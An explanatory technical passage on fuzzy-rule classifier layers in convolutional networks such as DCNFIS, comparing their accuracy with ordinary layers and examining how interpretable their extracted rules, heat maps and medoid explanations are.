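One of Xi's experiments at first favoured the fuzzy layer, but the advantage depended on comparing it with a poorly trained ordinary network. The task was to tell holes from cracks in X-ray scans of 3D-printed metal. With 32 features, the fuzzy network averaged 92.17% over 30 runs, against 74.17% for the ordinary one. The test set contained only ten different scans, each shown in four orientations. After the change to a sigmoid, the ordinary network got every test image right, while the fuzzy network with the head start averaged 91.75%. That average excludes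 the half of its runs that Xi discarded because training had failed.

### DCNFIS on small images

Yeganejou and colleagues tested DCNFIS on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and two collections of small colour photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. They used three convolutional bases: LeNet, the much deeper ResNet, and Wide ResNet, which has more filters in each layer. They trained each network ten times. Their average test accuracies include these:

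| Images | Base | Ordinary | DCNFIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.21 | 99.23 |
| MNIST | ResNet | 99.57 | 99.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet | 90.36 | 90.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet | 94.64 | 94.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 73.11 | 73.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 93.13 | 93.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 96.62 | 96.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 43.25 | 43.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 78.50 | 77.53 |

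Yeganejou and colleagues used a t-test to check which differences were larger than the variation between runs would explain. They found two, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet and CIFAR-100 with Wide ResNet, and the ordinary network was more accurate in both. Applied to the averages and standard deviations they report, the same test also gives a significant result for the two Fashion-MNIST differences, where the ordinary network was again more accurate. The fuzzy layer therefore probably lowers accuracy slightly in some cases. The loss is too small to matter for most purposes, except on CIFAR-100 with Wide ResNet, where the fuzzy version makes about one more mistake per hundred images.

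Preprocessing choices can change accuracy by as much as these differences. On Fashion-MNIST, DCNFIS was at first noticeably less accurate than the ordinary networks. Yeganejou and colleagues traced part of this gap to a common preprocessing step that subtracts the average training image from every image. Leaving out the step raised DCNFIS's test accuracy by 0.4 points, which is more than the remaining gap.

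They also rank DCNFIS first among fuzzy image classifiers, with 96.68% on CIFAR-10. Their own earlier methods get 91.87% with Gustafson-Kessel clusters and 59.29% with fuzzy c-means. The ranking is weak evidence about the rules themselves, because the 96.68% depends heavily on Wide ResNet, which reaches 96.62% with an ordinary classifier. With LeNet as its base, the same fuzzy classifier gets 73.39% and would rank below several of the methods it beats in the list.

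### The ImageNet result

The most striking results for DCNFIS come from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs. The fuzzy network beat the ordinary one there, by more than seven points in one comparison. Both networks used the Xception base, which was pretrained in the "fine-tuned" runs.

| Training | Ordinary | DCNFIS |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 200 passes | 75.99 | 77.62 |
| From scratch, 200 passes | 67.83 | 67.32 |
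| From scratch, 300 passes | 67.92 | 74.93 |
| From scratch, 400 passes | 67.92 | 75.18 |

The ordinary network in this comparison was weaker than it needed to be. In *Xception*, Chollet (2016) reported 79.0% for the same architecture, higher than every figure in the table. Chollet trained it with dropout, which sets a random half of the features to zero at each training step so that the classifier cannot rely too heavily on any few of them. Yeganejou and colleagues trained both networks without dropout because no version of it existed for their fuzzy classifier, and they acknowledge that this lowered the ordinary network's score.

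Dropout suits an ordinary layer better than a fuzzy one. In an ordinary layer, a feature set to zero adds nothing to the score of any class. But a fuzzy rule treats zero like any other value, so if its curve is centred at 0.8, a zero counts as evidence against the rule.

Without dropout, the ordinary network overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. After 200 passes it classified more than 99% of the training images correctly but only 67.83% of the new ones. Further training had almost no errors left to correct, so its score hardly moved in the next 200 passes. DCNFIS, which classified only 87% of the training images correctly after the first 200 passes, continued to improve. The experiment suggests that the fuzzy classifier overfits less when neither network has dropout, but it does not show that adding rules improves a properly trained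 Xception.

The fine-tuned comparison has a similar problem. The experiment started from a trained Xception network that reaches 79.0% as supplied, according to its documentation, TensorFlow's *Module*. Yeganejou and colleagues replaced its classifier with a new ordinary one, trained without dropout, and got 75.99%. Their fuzzy classifier reached 77.62%, recovering about half of the loss. For someone considering replacing the supplied network's last layer with rules, the relevant change is the 1.4-point drop from 79.0%.

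The fuzzy classifier is also larger. Xception passes 2,048 features to its classifier, so an ordinary last layer for a thousand classes has about 2 million weights. The curves of the fuzzy rules add another 4.1 million parameters. Yeganejou and colleagues suspect that size explains the better result. Extra layers can also help an ordinary classifier. When Chollet added two large layers before the last one, Xception's score on a Google collection of 350 million images rose slightly, from 6.70 to 6.78 (higher is better). To separate the effect of the rules from that of size, researchers would have to compare DCNFIS with an ordinary classifier that has as many parameters, and give each its best available protection against overfitting.

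### A comparison from 2026

These scores and tests are old. Convolutional networks had reached 99.77% on MNIST by 2012, and Xception dates from 2016. More recently, Shankar and colleagues trained three ordinary networks and their fuzzy counterparts on the four collections of small images. The fuzzy version was more accurate in seven of the 12 pairs and less accurate in five. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, no pair differed by more than 0.3 points. The differences were much larger on CIFAR-100, where the fuzzy classifier gained 5.7 points with VGG (54.74% against 49.09%) and lost 3.0 with ResNet18 (49.95% against 52.98%).

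The large differences are weak evidence, because Shankar and colleagues give one figure for each network and no measure of how much it varies between runs. Their ordinary ResNet18 scored only 82.52% on CIFAR-10, while the deeper ResNet of Yeganejou and colleagues had reached 93.13%. Networks this far below their best accuracy can probably gain or lose a few points through small changes in training. The 12 differences average almost exactly zero, which fits the earlier DCNFIS results better than it fits a general loss or gain in accuracy.

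Results on deliberately altered images were also mixed. Under the mildest attack on Fashion-MNIST, ResNet18 was right on 30.2% of the images with the fuzzy classifier and 25.4% without it. Under the mildest attack on CIFAR-10, the simple convolutional network did worse with the fuzzy classifier, scoring 29.6% compared with 32.9% without it.

### What this means for the trade-off

A fuzzy layer like the one in DCNFIS can replace the last layer of these networks with little or no loss of accuracy. This is useful because people would be unlikely to adopt the rules if they made the network much worse. But these experiments measured only accuracy. They would be evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only if the fuzzy networks were also easier to understand.

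Xi noted that interpretability has no standard measure and used the number of features and rules as a rough substitute. By that measure, the 2018 networks showed a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Xi considered 64 features too many to be very interpretable, so the example displayed was a network with 32 features and five rules, with an accuracy of 93.11% instead of 96.92%. With the sigmoid, going from 64 features to 32 lowered accuracy on the digits by only 0.3 points, so how much accuracy a simpler rule base loses depends a good deal on how well one can train it. DCNFIS avoids this loss by not simplifying its rules, and on ImageNet it keeps all 2,048 features in each of its thousand rules.

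Counting rules and features also doesn't measure whether the fuzzy sets mean anything. In *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, Fumanal-Idocin (2025) argues that an interpretable system must divide each input sensibly into terms such as "low" and "high", as well as have few rules. Accuracy cannot show whether such terms have kept their meaning. In the fan example, moving the curve for "warm" removed the error just as well as raising the speed did.

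## What do the extracted rules say?

The rules extracted from a network's fuzzy layer are IF-THEN statements with almost no words that describe an image. Researchers have therefore added pictures, but most of what the pictures show comes from methods that also work on networks without rules.

### The rules as printed

One rule that Xi and Panoutsos print begins "IF Feature 1 is A1, and Feature 2 is B1" and ends "THEN the Output class is O1". It comes from a digit network with 32 features and five rules, so the full rule has 32 conditions, but they draw only four. A1 is the name of a bell curve. One could rename it "low" or "about 0.3", but the reader still wouldn't know what Feature 1 represents.

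Some conditions may also exclude very little. Training can widen a curve up to a width of 0.6. If a curve that wide is centred at 0.5, every feature value between 0 and 1 satisfies the condition to a degree of about 0.5 or more.

The feature numbers don't help explain the rules either. Xi acknowledges in the thesis that the features come out in a random order after every training run, so they have no fixed linguistic meaning. The order varies because training starts from random weights and the positions in the list are interchangeable. Swapping features 1 and 17, along with their weights and curves, would not change the network's answer for any image.

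A retrained network could divide the information in the image among its 32 features differently. Someone who had worked out what feature 1 responds to would therefore have to search for that feature again, and might not find it.

Xi's later design, which has one rule for each class, produces similar rules. For a network that distinguishes cracks from holes in X-ray scans of metal, the printed rule starts with features 30, 8 and 9. Xi sorted the conditions by how well one particular scan meets them, so other features could come first for another scan. For this scan, the crack rule's output was 0.986 and the hole rule's was 0.014.

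Sorting a rule's conditions by membership degree can hide the ones that determined the classification. Suppose a scan meets the condition on feature 30 to degree 0.99 in the crack rule and 0.97 in the hole rule. On feature 5, the degrees are 0.60 and 0.05. Feature 30 comes first in the printed crack rule, although it barely distinguishes the two classes. The degree for feature 5 is 12 times higher in the crack rule than in the hole rule, but feature 5 appears far down the list, or not at all if the display stops after four conditions.

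A reader also needs to know how a rule's conditions combine. At one point the thesis describes a rule's output as the sum of its memberships, but the layer's formula multiplies them, as the fan controller does. If an input badly fails one condition, the near-zero membership brings the product close to zero but barely changes a sum of 32 terms.

For DCNFIS, Yeganejou and colleagues print the general form of a rule without the numbers from a trained network. In the printed form, if feature 1 is *M*₁, feature 2 is *M*₂ and so on through all the features, then the logarithm of the class's probability equals the class's score minus the logarithm of the sum of all the scores. That must be a slip, because softmax raises *e* to the power of each score before adding them up. In the worked example with scores of 0 and −1, the printed formula would require the logarithm of −1, which is not a real number.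 The corrected formula gives −0.31, the logarithm of the right probability, 0.73. Even with the correction, the THEN part of each rule depends on the scores of all the other rules, so nobody can work out a class's probability from its rule alone.

### How five rules produce ten digits

The two rules that Xi and Panoutsos draw have constants near 0 and 9 in their THEN parts. Like the fan controller, their network averages the constants by firing strength. Suppose the rule for 0 fires at 0.6, the rule for 9 fires at 0.4, and the others don't fire. The output is

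(0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 9) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 3.6.

The network rounds this to 4, though neither rule mentions 4.

Xi and Panoutsos apply softmax to the logarithms of the firing strengths. Raising *e* to the power of a logarithm gives back the original number, so this softmax divides each firing strength by the total. The results are the rule weights, here 0.6 and 0.4, and the averaging and rounding come afterwards. Xi and Panoutsos also say that softmax turns the fuzzy statements into class labels, but unlike DCNFIS, their formula does not give each digit its own score.

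Averaging makes sense for the fan because a speed of 65% is between 20% and 80%. But the digits are only class names, and a 4 is not a mixture of a 0 and a 9. Someone who saw these two rules fire would reasonably conclude that the image looked partly like a 0 and partly like a 9.

The method can still classify well, because training can adjust the features until images of a 4 produce the right mixture of rules. With only these two rules, the rule for 9 must have between 39% and 50% of the weight for the output to round to 4. Slightly less gives a 3 and slightly more gives a 5. A reader therefore needs the exact firing strengths, because words such as "strongly" or "partly" are too imprecise to identify the digit.

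For a picture of a sneaker, Xi's thesis displays three rules with constants of about 0.1, 9 and 5. In the clothing dataset, 0 stands for T-shirts and tops, 9 for ankle boots and 5 for sandals. Sneakers are class 7, and none of the three constants is close to that. Equal weights on the sandal and ankle boot rules would give 7, which fits the idea that a sneaker is somewhere between the two, but two ninths of the weight on the T-shirt rule and seven ninths on the boot rule would also give about 7. Unless a rule that Xi does not display has a constant near 7, the network can only reach the right answer by such a mixture.

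For a handwritten 0, the three displayed rules have constants of about 0.015, 9 and 4. The first rule matches the digit, but it needs nearly all the weight for the output to round to 0. If the rule for 9 has even 6% of the weight and the first rule has the rest, the output rounds to 1. Xi's later design and DCNFIS avoid this problem because each class has its own rule and score.

### How Xi traces features back to the image

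Since the features have no names, Xi tries to show where in the image they come from. The method, which the thesis calls trackback, uses the layers just before the rules. In the digit network, the 9,216 numbers from the pooling layer form a grid of 12 × 12 cells with 64 numbers in each, and each cell depends on a patch of 6 × 6 pixels. Trackback goes from the 32 features back to this grid:

1. Rank the rules by their fuzzy entropy for the image, and select the features with the highest memberships in each rule.
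2. Use least squares to estimate a list of 9,216 numbers that the fully connected layer would turn into the selected feature values.
3. Arrange these numbers in the shape of the grid, and multiply each one by the number that the pooling layer actually produced in the same place.
4. Draw the result as a heat map.

Fuzzy entropy measures how undecided the memberships are. For one membership *μ* it is

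−[*μ* ln *μ* + (1 − *μ*) ln(1 − *μ*)],

and the entropy of a rule is usually the average over its conditions. It is 0 when a membership is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the membership is 0.5. Xi uses it to find the most "active" rules for an image, but it does not measure activity, as three invented rules with two conditions each show:

| Rule | Memberships | Firing strength | Fuzzy entropy |
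|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 and 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Rule A fits the image well and rule B hardly fits at all, yet they have the same entropy. Ranking the rules from highest to lowest entropy would put rule C first, ahead of the rule that contributes most to the answer. Ranking them by firing strength would be more direct. In their system for ship engines, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues select the rules that fire most strongly, then use gradients to estimate which features most affect those rules.

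The least-squares step also has infinitely many exact solutions, because it estimates 9,216 numbers from at most 32 feature values. Standard software usually returns the solution with the smallest sum of squares, so the estimated list is not a record of what the network computed for the image. The pooling layer's output is such a record, and the estimated list only makes some parts of it brighter and others darker.

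The rules contribute to the heat map only by selecting features. The remaining steps use the fully connected layer and the pooling layer, which an ordinary convolutional network also has. Xi states that the procedure works on a network of this structure with or without the fuzzy layer, and sees the fuzzy layer's advantage as linking the heat maps to linguistic rules. The fuzzy layer does provide that link, but the link doesn't describe in words what each feature represents. If a heat map for feature 30 is bright along the edge of a crack, the feature might respond to the crack's darkness, its direction, or its contrast with the surrounding metal.

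Xi presents one heat map per rule for the handwritten 0 and the sneaker, and considers these maps enough to understand why the network chose a class. One of the maps for the 0 belongs to the rule whose constant is 9. A reader would have to combine that map with the others in the right proportions to follow the network's answer, but the proportions are not shown in the maps.

### Typical images in DCNFIS

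Yeganejou and colleagues use whole images to explain their rules. After training, they proceed as follows:

1. They run every training image through the network and record its features and the firing strength of each rule.
2. They assign each image to the rule that fires most strongly for it, which gives one group of images per rule.
3. Within each group, they add up the distances from each image to all the others, using the features.
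4. They take the image with the smallest total, the medoid, as the representative of the group.
5. They draw a saliency map of the medoid and offer it as the explanation for the whole group.

Unlike an average, a medoid is always a real image that can be shown. Suppose a group has five images and only one feature, with values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15. The average is 5, but no image has that value. The medoid is the image with the value 3, because its distances to the others add up to 16, the smallest total. The images at 2 and 4 each have a total of 17.

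In DCNFIS the trained rules form the groups, whereas Yeganejou's 2018 thesis used a separate clustering method. But the rules have no further role in choosing the medoid. A rule might have a very narrow curve for feature 1 and an almost flat one for feature 2, so feature 2 hardly affects its firing strength. An ordinary distance still weights both features equally when the medoid is chosen. The medoid may not be the image closest to the centre of the rule's curves.

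The groups can also differ from the network's answers, because the firing strength leaves out the linear term. In the worked example for DCNFIS, rule 1 fires more strongly than rule 2. If the constant *b* of rule 2 were 2 instead of 0, rule 2 would have the higher score and the network would choose its class, but the image would stay in rule 1's group.

The groups are probably close to the labelled classes, since the DCNFIS network that Yeganejou and colleagues examined classified 98.1% of its Fashion-MNIST training images correctly. The medoid of the boot rule is then roughly the most typical ankle boot. One could find a similar image by grouping the images by an ordinary network's predictions.

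A single typical image, the medoid, can be a poor guide to a varied class. Yeganejou and colleagues picked out 32 sleeveless tops from the class of T-shirts and tops. The network classified 31 of them correctly, but they look unlike the medoid, which has sleeves. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, the sleeveless tops lay together at some distance from the medoid. The researchers conclude that the explanation holds only locally in such a class, and suggest splitting the group so that each part has its own medoid.

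The saliency maps add some detail. According to Yeganejou and colleagues, the network recognises an ankle boot by its heel and upper surface. On the map for dresses, they see a long, nearly vertical line from the armpit to the hip, while on the map for T-shirts the line fades out around the middle of the torso. These descriptions are much easier to understand than a condition on feature 1, but the printed rule contains no terms like "heel" or "armpit". Those words come from people who looked at the maps and knew what boots and dresses are.

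### How guided backpropagation draws the maps

The choice of method affects what a saliency map shows. In the 2018 thesis, Yeganejou used three methods on the digits. One was layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. Another was Taylor decomposition, which starts from a similar image for which the network's output is zero, favoring no decision, and estimates how each pixel moves the output away from zero. For DCNFIS, Yeganejou and colleagues chose the third method, guided backpropagation, because it scored highest on their numerical measures and its maps looked best to them.

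Guided backpropagation is a modified way to compute a gradient. An ordinary gradient shows how much a class's score would rise or fall if a pixel became slightly brighter. To compute it, the computer works backwards from the score, passing a signal through each layer to the pixels. Most convolutional networks contain ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If a ReLU's input is negative, a slight change to it leaves the output at zero, so the ordinary computation blocks the signal there.

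Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a different rule with the deconvnet, which runs a trained network's operations in reverse to show which pattern in an image activated a chosen unit. At each ReLU, the deconvnet blocks the signal if the signal itself is negative, whatever the unit's input was. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg and colleagues' *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), applies both rules, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. For four units with invented values, the three methods pass on these signals:

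| Input to the unit | Signal coming back | Ordinary gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation keeps only the signal at the first unit, which was active and raised the class score. The third unit was also active but lowered the score, so the method discards this evidence against the class.

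The finished map can still contain negative pixels because the signal passes through one more set of filters after the last ReLU on the way back to the image, and negative weights in those filters turn positive signals negative. Yeganejou and colleagues colour strongly negative pixels yellow and read them as evidence against a class. For instance, they suggest that the yellow area just below the end of each short sleeve means long sleeves would count against a T-shirt. The yellow areas can show only part of such evidence because the method has already removed the rest.

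Springenberg and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet. Unlike the deconvnet, it did not need a record of where each pooling layer had found its largest values. But a clean picture may still be misleading. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* argues that both methods partly reconstruct the image in a way unrelated to the network's decision.

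The method was designed for ordinary convolutional networks, but in DCNFIS the fuzzy rule does influence the map. If the calculation starts from the score of a class, the signal for each feature is

−*β*(*x* − *μ*) + *W*.

The first term comes from the rule's IF part, and *W* comes from its THEN part. In the worked example, the image has features (1, 2), rule 1 has centres at (1, 1), every *β* is 1, and the weights are (0.5, 0). The signal for feature 1 is 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The feature is at the centre of its curve, where the curve is flat, so the IF part adds nothing even though the image meets this condition perfectly. The signal for feature 2 is −1 + 0 = −1, because the feature is above its centre and raising it would lower the score. If the feature comes from a ReLU, guided backpropagation replaces this −1 with zero.

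The map for this image would then depend only on feature 1 and its weight in the linear term. The rule's IF part, which people are supposed to read, would have no effect on it. This will not happen for every image, because features below their centres give a positive signal and can appear in the map. But a bright area on such a map does not mean that the image meets a condition of the rule there.

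*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* links its rules more closely to images. The conditions refer to prototypes, which are reference points among the features of small image patches. The system can display each prototype as the nearest real patch from the training images, so a reader can see an example of the tissue that a condition such as "Abnormal: High" refers to.

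## How does a fuzzy layer differ from the ordinary last layer it replaces?

An ordinary last layer also gives every class a score. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the scores to softmax. DCNFIS keeps this calculation as the THEN part of its rules. The IF part adds another sum to each score, −½ Σⱼ *β*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)², so anything only the fuzzy layer can do must come from that sum. Yeganejou and colleagues do not work out how much difference it makes. The calculations below are not in their paper, but need only its formula and school algebra.

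### A centre that can move without changing the output

One feature contributes −½*β*(*x* − *μ*)² + *Wx* to the score of a rule. Completing the square gives

−½*β*(*x* − *μ*)² + *Wx* = −½*β*(*x* − *μ* − *W*/*β*)² + constant,

where the constant is *μW* + *W*²/(2*β*). The linear term therefore only slides the curve sideways by *W*/*β* and raises or lowers it, and the rule's own constant *b* can absorb the change in height.

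Suppose *β* = 2, *μ* = 1 and *W* = 4. The printed rule is then "IF feature 1 is about 1". But a rule with the condition "about 3", no linear weight and a *b* that is larger by 8 gives every image the same score. So does a rule with the condition "about 10", a weight of −14 and a suitable *b*. The training error depends only on the output, so it is the same for all these versions. Which centre appears in the printed rule depends on the random starting values and the path that training took. A reader would probably take "about 1" for the typical value of the feature in that class, although the score is highest at 3.

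The choice of version can also change the medoids, because DCNFIS groups the images by firing strength, which leaves out the linear term. Suppose a second rule has *β* = 2, a centre at 4 and no linear weight, and both constants are 0. For an image with *x* = 3, the log firing strengths are −4 for the first rule and −1 for the second, so the image goes in the second group. Rewriting the first rule with its centre at 3 raises its log firing strength to 0, which moves the image to the first group. The network predicts the first class either way. Grouping the images by score instead of firing strength would avoid the problem.

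The centres make up half of the new parameters but add nothing to what the layer can compute, because the linear weights can already move the curves. When multiplied out, each score is a weighted sum of the features and their squares, plus a constant. An ordinary last layer could compute the same scores if it also received the square of each feature as input.

### When the squares cancel

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If a feature has the same *β* in every rule, its squared term −½*βx*² is the same in every score and cancels. The two-rule example used earlier to explain DCNFIS is such a case, since every *β* in it is 1. Apart from the shared term −½(*x*₁² + *x*₂²), its scores are:

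- Rule 1: 1.5*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1
- Rule 2: 3*x*₁ + 2.5*x*₂ − 6.5

For the image with features (1, 2), these weights and constants give scores of 2.5 and 1.5. The original scores were 0 and −1, which also differ by 1, so the probability of class 1 is again 0.73. An ordinary last layer with these weights and constants would match the fuzzy layer's probabilities for every image.

The linear version shows that a class can extend far beyond the region its rule's bell curve seems to cover. A straight line, *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 3.67, separates the classes, and everything beyond it belongs to class 2, however far away it is. An image at (20, 20) is so far from the centre of rule 2, at (3, 2), that the rule's firing strength is about 10⁻¹³³. The network still gives class 2 a probability of almost exactly 1, because rule 1 fits even worse.

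The fuzzy layer does something new only where *β* differs between rules. Suppose two rules are both centred at 5, but the first has *β* = 1 and the second has *β* = 0.1 and a constant of −1. The first rule then wins for values between about 3.5 and 6.5, and the second wins outside that range. An ordinary layer with two classes can divide the range of a feature only once, so it could not pick out a middle range without help from the convolutional base. Linear and quadratic discriminant analysis differ in the same way. Classes with equally shaped clouds of points have straight boundaries, and other classes have curved ones.

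How much a trained DCNFIS differs from an ordinary layer therefore depends on how much its values of *β* vary from rule to rule. Yeganejou and colleagues do not report this variation, and the nearly equal accuracies of the two kinds of network are consistent with either a small or a large one.

### Adding where ANFIS multiplies

As an earlier example showed, DCNFIS can rank the classes differently from the ANFIS of 1993, because it adds the linear term to the log firing strength. The reversal can also go the other way, as when two rules have log firing strengths of −1 and −2 and linear terms of 1 and 2.1. ANFIS multiplies the firing strengths, 0.37 and 0.14, by the linear terms to get 0.37 and 0.28, so it ranks rule 1 higher. DCNFIS gets −1 + 1 = 0 and −2 + 2.1 = 0.1, so it ranks rule 2 higher.

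DCNFIS adds each rule's linear term to the logarithm of its firing strength, which multiplies the firing strength by *e* raised to that term. In ANFIS, the second rule's larger linear term gives it an advantage of 2.1 to 1. In DCNFIS the advantage is *e*²·¹ to *e*¹, or 3.0 to 1, which outweighs the first rule's lead of 2.7 to 1 in firing strength. An accurate printout of a DCNFIS rule would therefore have an exponential after THEN instead of the textbook's linear formula.

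### How many conditions make one rule dominate

Hagras counted it as a strength of fuzzy systems that several rules usually apply at once, but this becomes rare with hundreds of features. Suppose an image fits rule 1 slightly better than rule 2, with an average gap of 0.02 in log membership per feature. An example is the gap between memberships of 0.80 and 0.784, which no one would describe in different words. Rule 1 then fires 1.08 times as strongly as rule 2 over four features, about 28,000 times as strongly over 512 features, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ times as strongly over the 2,048 features that Xception supplies.

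This need not reduce DCNFIS's accuracy. The network is meant to pick a single class, and an ordinary layer that sums over 512 features can produce equally confident outputs. But the decision can be hard for a reader to understand, because the winning and losing rules may look equally well satisfied on every condition.

Dominance does more harm in systems that average their rules' outputs, as the fan controller does. Cui, Wu and Xu (2021), in *Curse of Dimensionality for TSK Fuzzy Neural Networks*, traced the problem to the softmax that such systems in effect apply to their log firing strengths. In their example, three rules with log firing strengths of −0.1, −0.5 and −0.3 get 40%, 27% and 33% of the weight. If more features multiply these log strengths by a hundred, the first rule gets almost all the weight and the second gets about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of it.

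They then trained such systems on random data with between 5 and 2,000 features, and counted a rule as fired if it had more than 0.01% of the weight. With curves about as wide as the spread of the data, the number of fired rules dropped rapidly as features were added, and beyond a certain point adding rules did not increase that number. On a set of Amazon book reviews with 400 features, a few of the 60 rules had most of the weight on average. The systems were also harder to train, because the error changed more abruptly as the parameters changed.

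Cui and colleagues compared three remedies:

- **Wider curves.** These shrink all the log firing strengths, but the best width depends on the data. Starting with curves ten times as wide cut accuracy from 87.9% to 55.5% on a dataset with only ten features.
- **LogTSK.** This method, from an earlier system for predicting drivers' fatigue, weights each rule by −1 divided by its log firing strength. Multiplying all the log firing strengths by 100 then leaves the weights unchanged.
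- **HTSK.** Their own method takes the average of the log memberships instead of the sum. This has the same effect as making every curve √*D* times as wide, where *D* is the number of features.

They tested these methods on 14 datasets with 10 to 4,955 features, using 30 rules and ten runs each. Average accuracy was 84.7% for the ordinary system, 87.5% for LogTSK and 87.8% for HTSK. On the raw pixels of Fashion-MNIST, without any convolutional layers, HTSK raised accuracy from 83.6% to 88.1%.

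HTSK improves accuracy but may make the rules harder to read. With 512 features, it widens each curve about 23 times. If a curve originally had a standard deviation of 1, a value 3 units from its centre now has a membership of 0.99 instead of 0.01, so the condition excludes almost nothing. In the experiments on random data, nearly every rule also fired for every input. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, had identified this as a cause of poor interpretability, along with having many rules or many conditions in each rule. With hundreds of features, a designer therefore has to choose between letting one rule dominate, by a margin that can't be seen in its conditions, and letting many rules each contribute a little.

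The balance between rules can be delicate in the digit network of Xi and Panoutsos. Its rules for 0 and 9 produce a 4, as in the earlier example, only if the difference between their log firing strengths stays within a range of 0.45, or 0.014 per condition when spread over 32 conditions.

### Translating ordinary networks into rules

In *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems*, Jang and Sun (1993) proved that TSK fuzzy systems are equivalent to radial basis function networks under restrictions they described as minor. The network must have one unit per rule, the rules must have constant consequents, each rule must use bell curves of equal width, the fuzzy system must multiply memberships, and both must combine their outputs in the same way. According to Wu and colleagues, Hunt and others later extended the result to rules with linear consequents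 and curves of different widths.

Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, found a restriction missing from the claimed equivalence. They took a fuzzy system with two inputs and two fuzzy sets for each, which gives four rules and four curves, and converted it into a network with four units. The units started on a grid because rules that share a curve share a coordinate, but training moved each unit separately off the grid. Converting the network back required eight curves, so a set such as "hot" would have two definitions for the same input. The equivalence therefore survives training only if each curve belongs to a single rule. Jang replied that he and Sun had been describing how the output is calculated, not how the system trains, and that giving each rule its own curves solves the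 problem.

DCNFIS follows that advice, so it can train its rules as freely as a network, but the rules share no terms.

Two systems are equivalent in this sense if they compute exactly the same function. This is a stronger claim than universal approximation, which means that a system can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Wu and colleagues stress that approximation may take an enormous number of parameters, whereas equivalence takes relatively few. Yeganejou and colleagues chose ANFIS for DCNFIS partly because it can approximate any function, but that guarantee assumes that one can add as many rules as the function requires. DCNFIS has one rule for each class, and its scores contain only features and their squares, so the guarantee does not cover its classifier.

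Other researchers translated standard networks with weighted sums and S-shaped activation functions into fuzzy rules. Benítez, Castro and Requena (1997), in *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?*, offered an interpretation after which networks "will no longer be seen as black boxes". Kolman and Margaliot (2005), in *Are artificial neural networks white boxes?*, constructed a Mamdani rule base mathematically equivalent to a standard network and used it to extract knowledge from networks and to put knowledge into them. The book *Knowledge-Based Neurocomputing* (2009) develops the same idea and adds that the equivalence holds in both directions.

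Translating a network exactly into rules can leave it just as hard to interpret, as Mantas, Puche and Mantas (2006) show with one of their own theorems in *Extraction of similarity based fuzzy rules from artificial neural networks*. Any network that chooses between two classes by checking whether its output *h*(*x*) is positive is equivalent to two rules, "IF *h*(*x*) is positive THEN class 1" and "IF *h*(*x*) is not positive THEN class 2". Checking either condition still requires the whole network, and they write that "the interpretability has not been improved".

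The translation Mantas and colleagues prefer also has two rules, with one condition for each hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output). Each condition concerns how similar the input is to the unit's list of weights. An ordinary AND cannot join the conditions, because a strong input to one unit can make up for a weak input to another. The researchers instead use an operator that combines memberships *a* and *b* into *ab*/(*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). It turns 0.8 and 0.8 into 0.94, and 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.5. The printed rules need special words such as "largerOR" and "smallerAND", which make sense only with this operator.

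The table gives the size of each translation for a network with 100 inputs, 20 hidden units and two classes, using the counts from Mantas and colleagues.

| Translation | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benítez and colleagues | 20 | 100 |
| Kolman and Margaliot | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Mantas and colleagues, preferred version | 2 | 20, plus one for a constant |
| Mantas and colleagues, trivial version | 2 | 1 |

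All four translations give the same answers as the network, so the number of rules depends on which translation someone chose. A short rule base therefore does not show that the network is simple.

Fuzzy classifiers also have equivalents outside neural networks. Kuncheva (2000), in *How Good Are Fuzzy If-Then Classifiers?*, relates them to methods that classify a new case by the stored examples near it. She also shows that a class of TSK classifiers with a rule for every combination of labels works like a lookup table, whatever the shape of the curves. For example, when the strongest rule decides, that rule always combines the best-fitting label for each feature, so only the points where the best-fitting label changes can affect the answer.

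### Is a translation an interpretation?

If every network can be written as rules, then having rules does not distinguish an interpretable network from any other. Benítez and colleagues concluded from these theorems that networks were never really black boxes, but the theorems support the opposite conclusion at least as well.

For the last layer, the translation takes only a few lines. Because matching widths cancel, anyone can run the algebra of the two-rule example backwards. Start from the ordinary layer with weights (1.5, 1) and (3, 2.5) and constants −1 and −6.5. Use the weights as centres, set every *β* to 1, remove the linear terms and change the constants to 0.625 and 1.125. The result is a fuzzy layer:

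- IF feature 1 is about 1.5 and feature 2 is about 1 THEN class 1.
- IF feature 1 is about 3 and feature 2 is about 2.5 THEN class 2.

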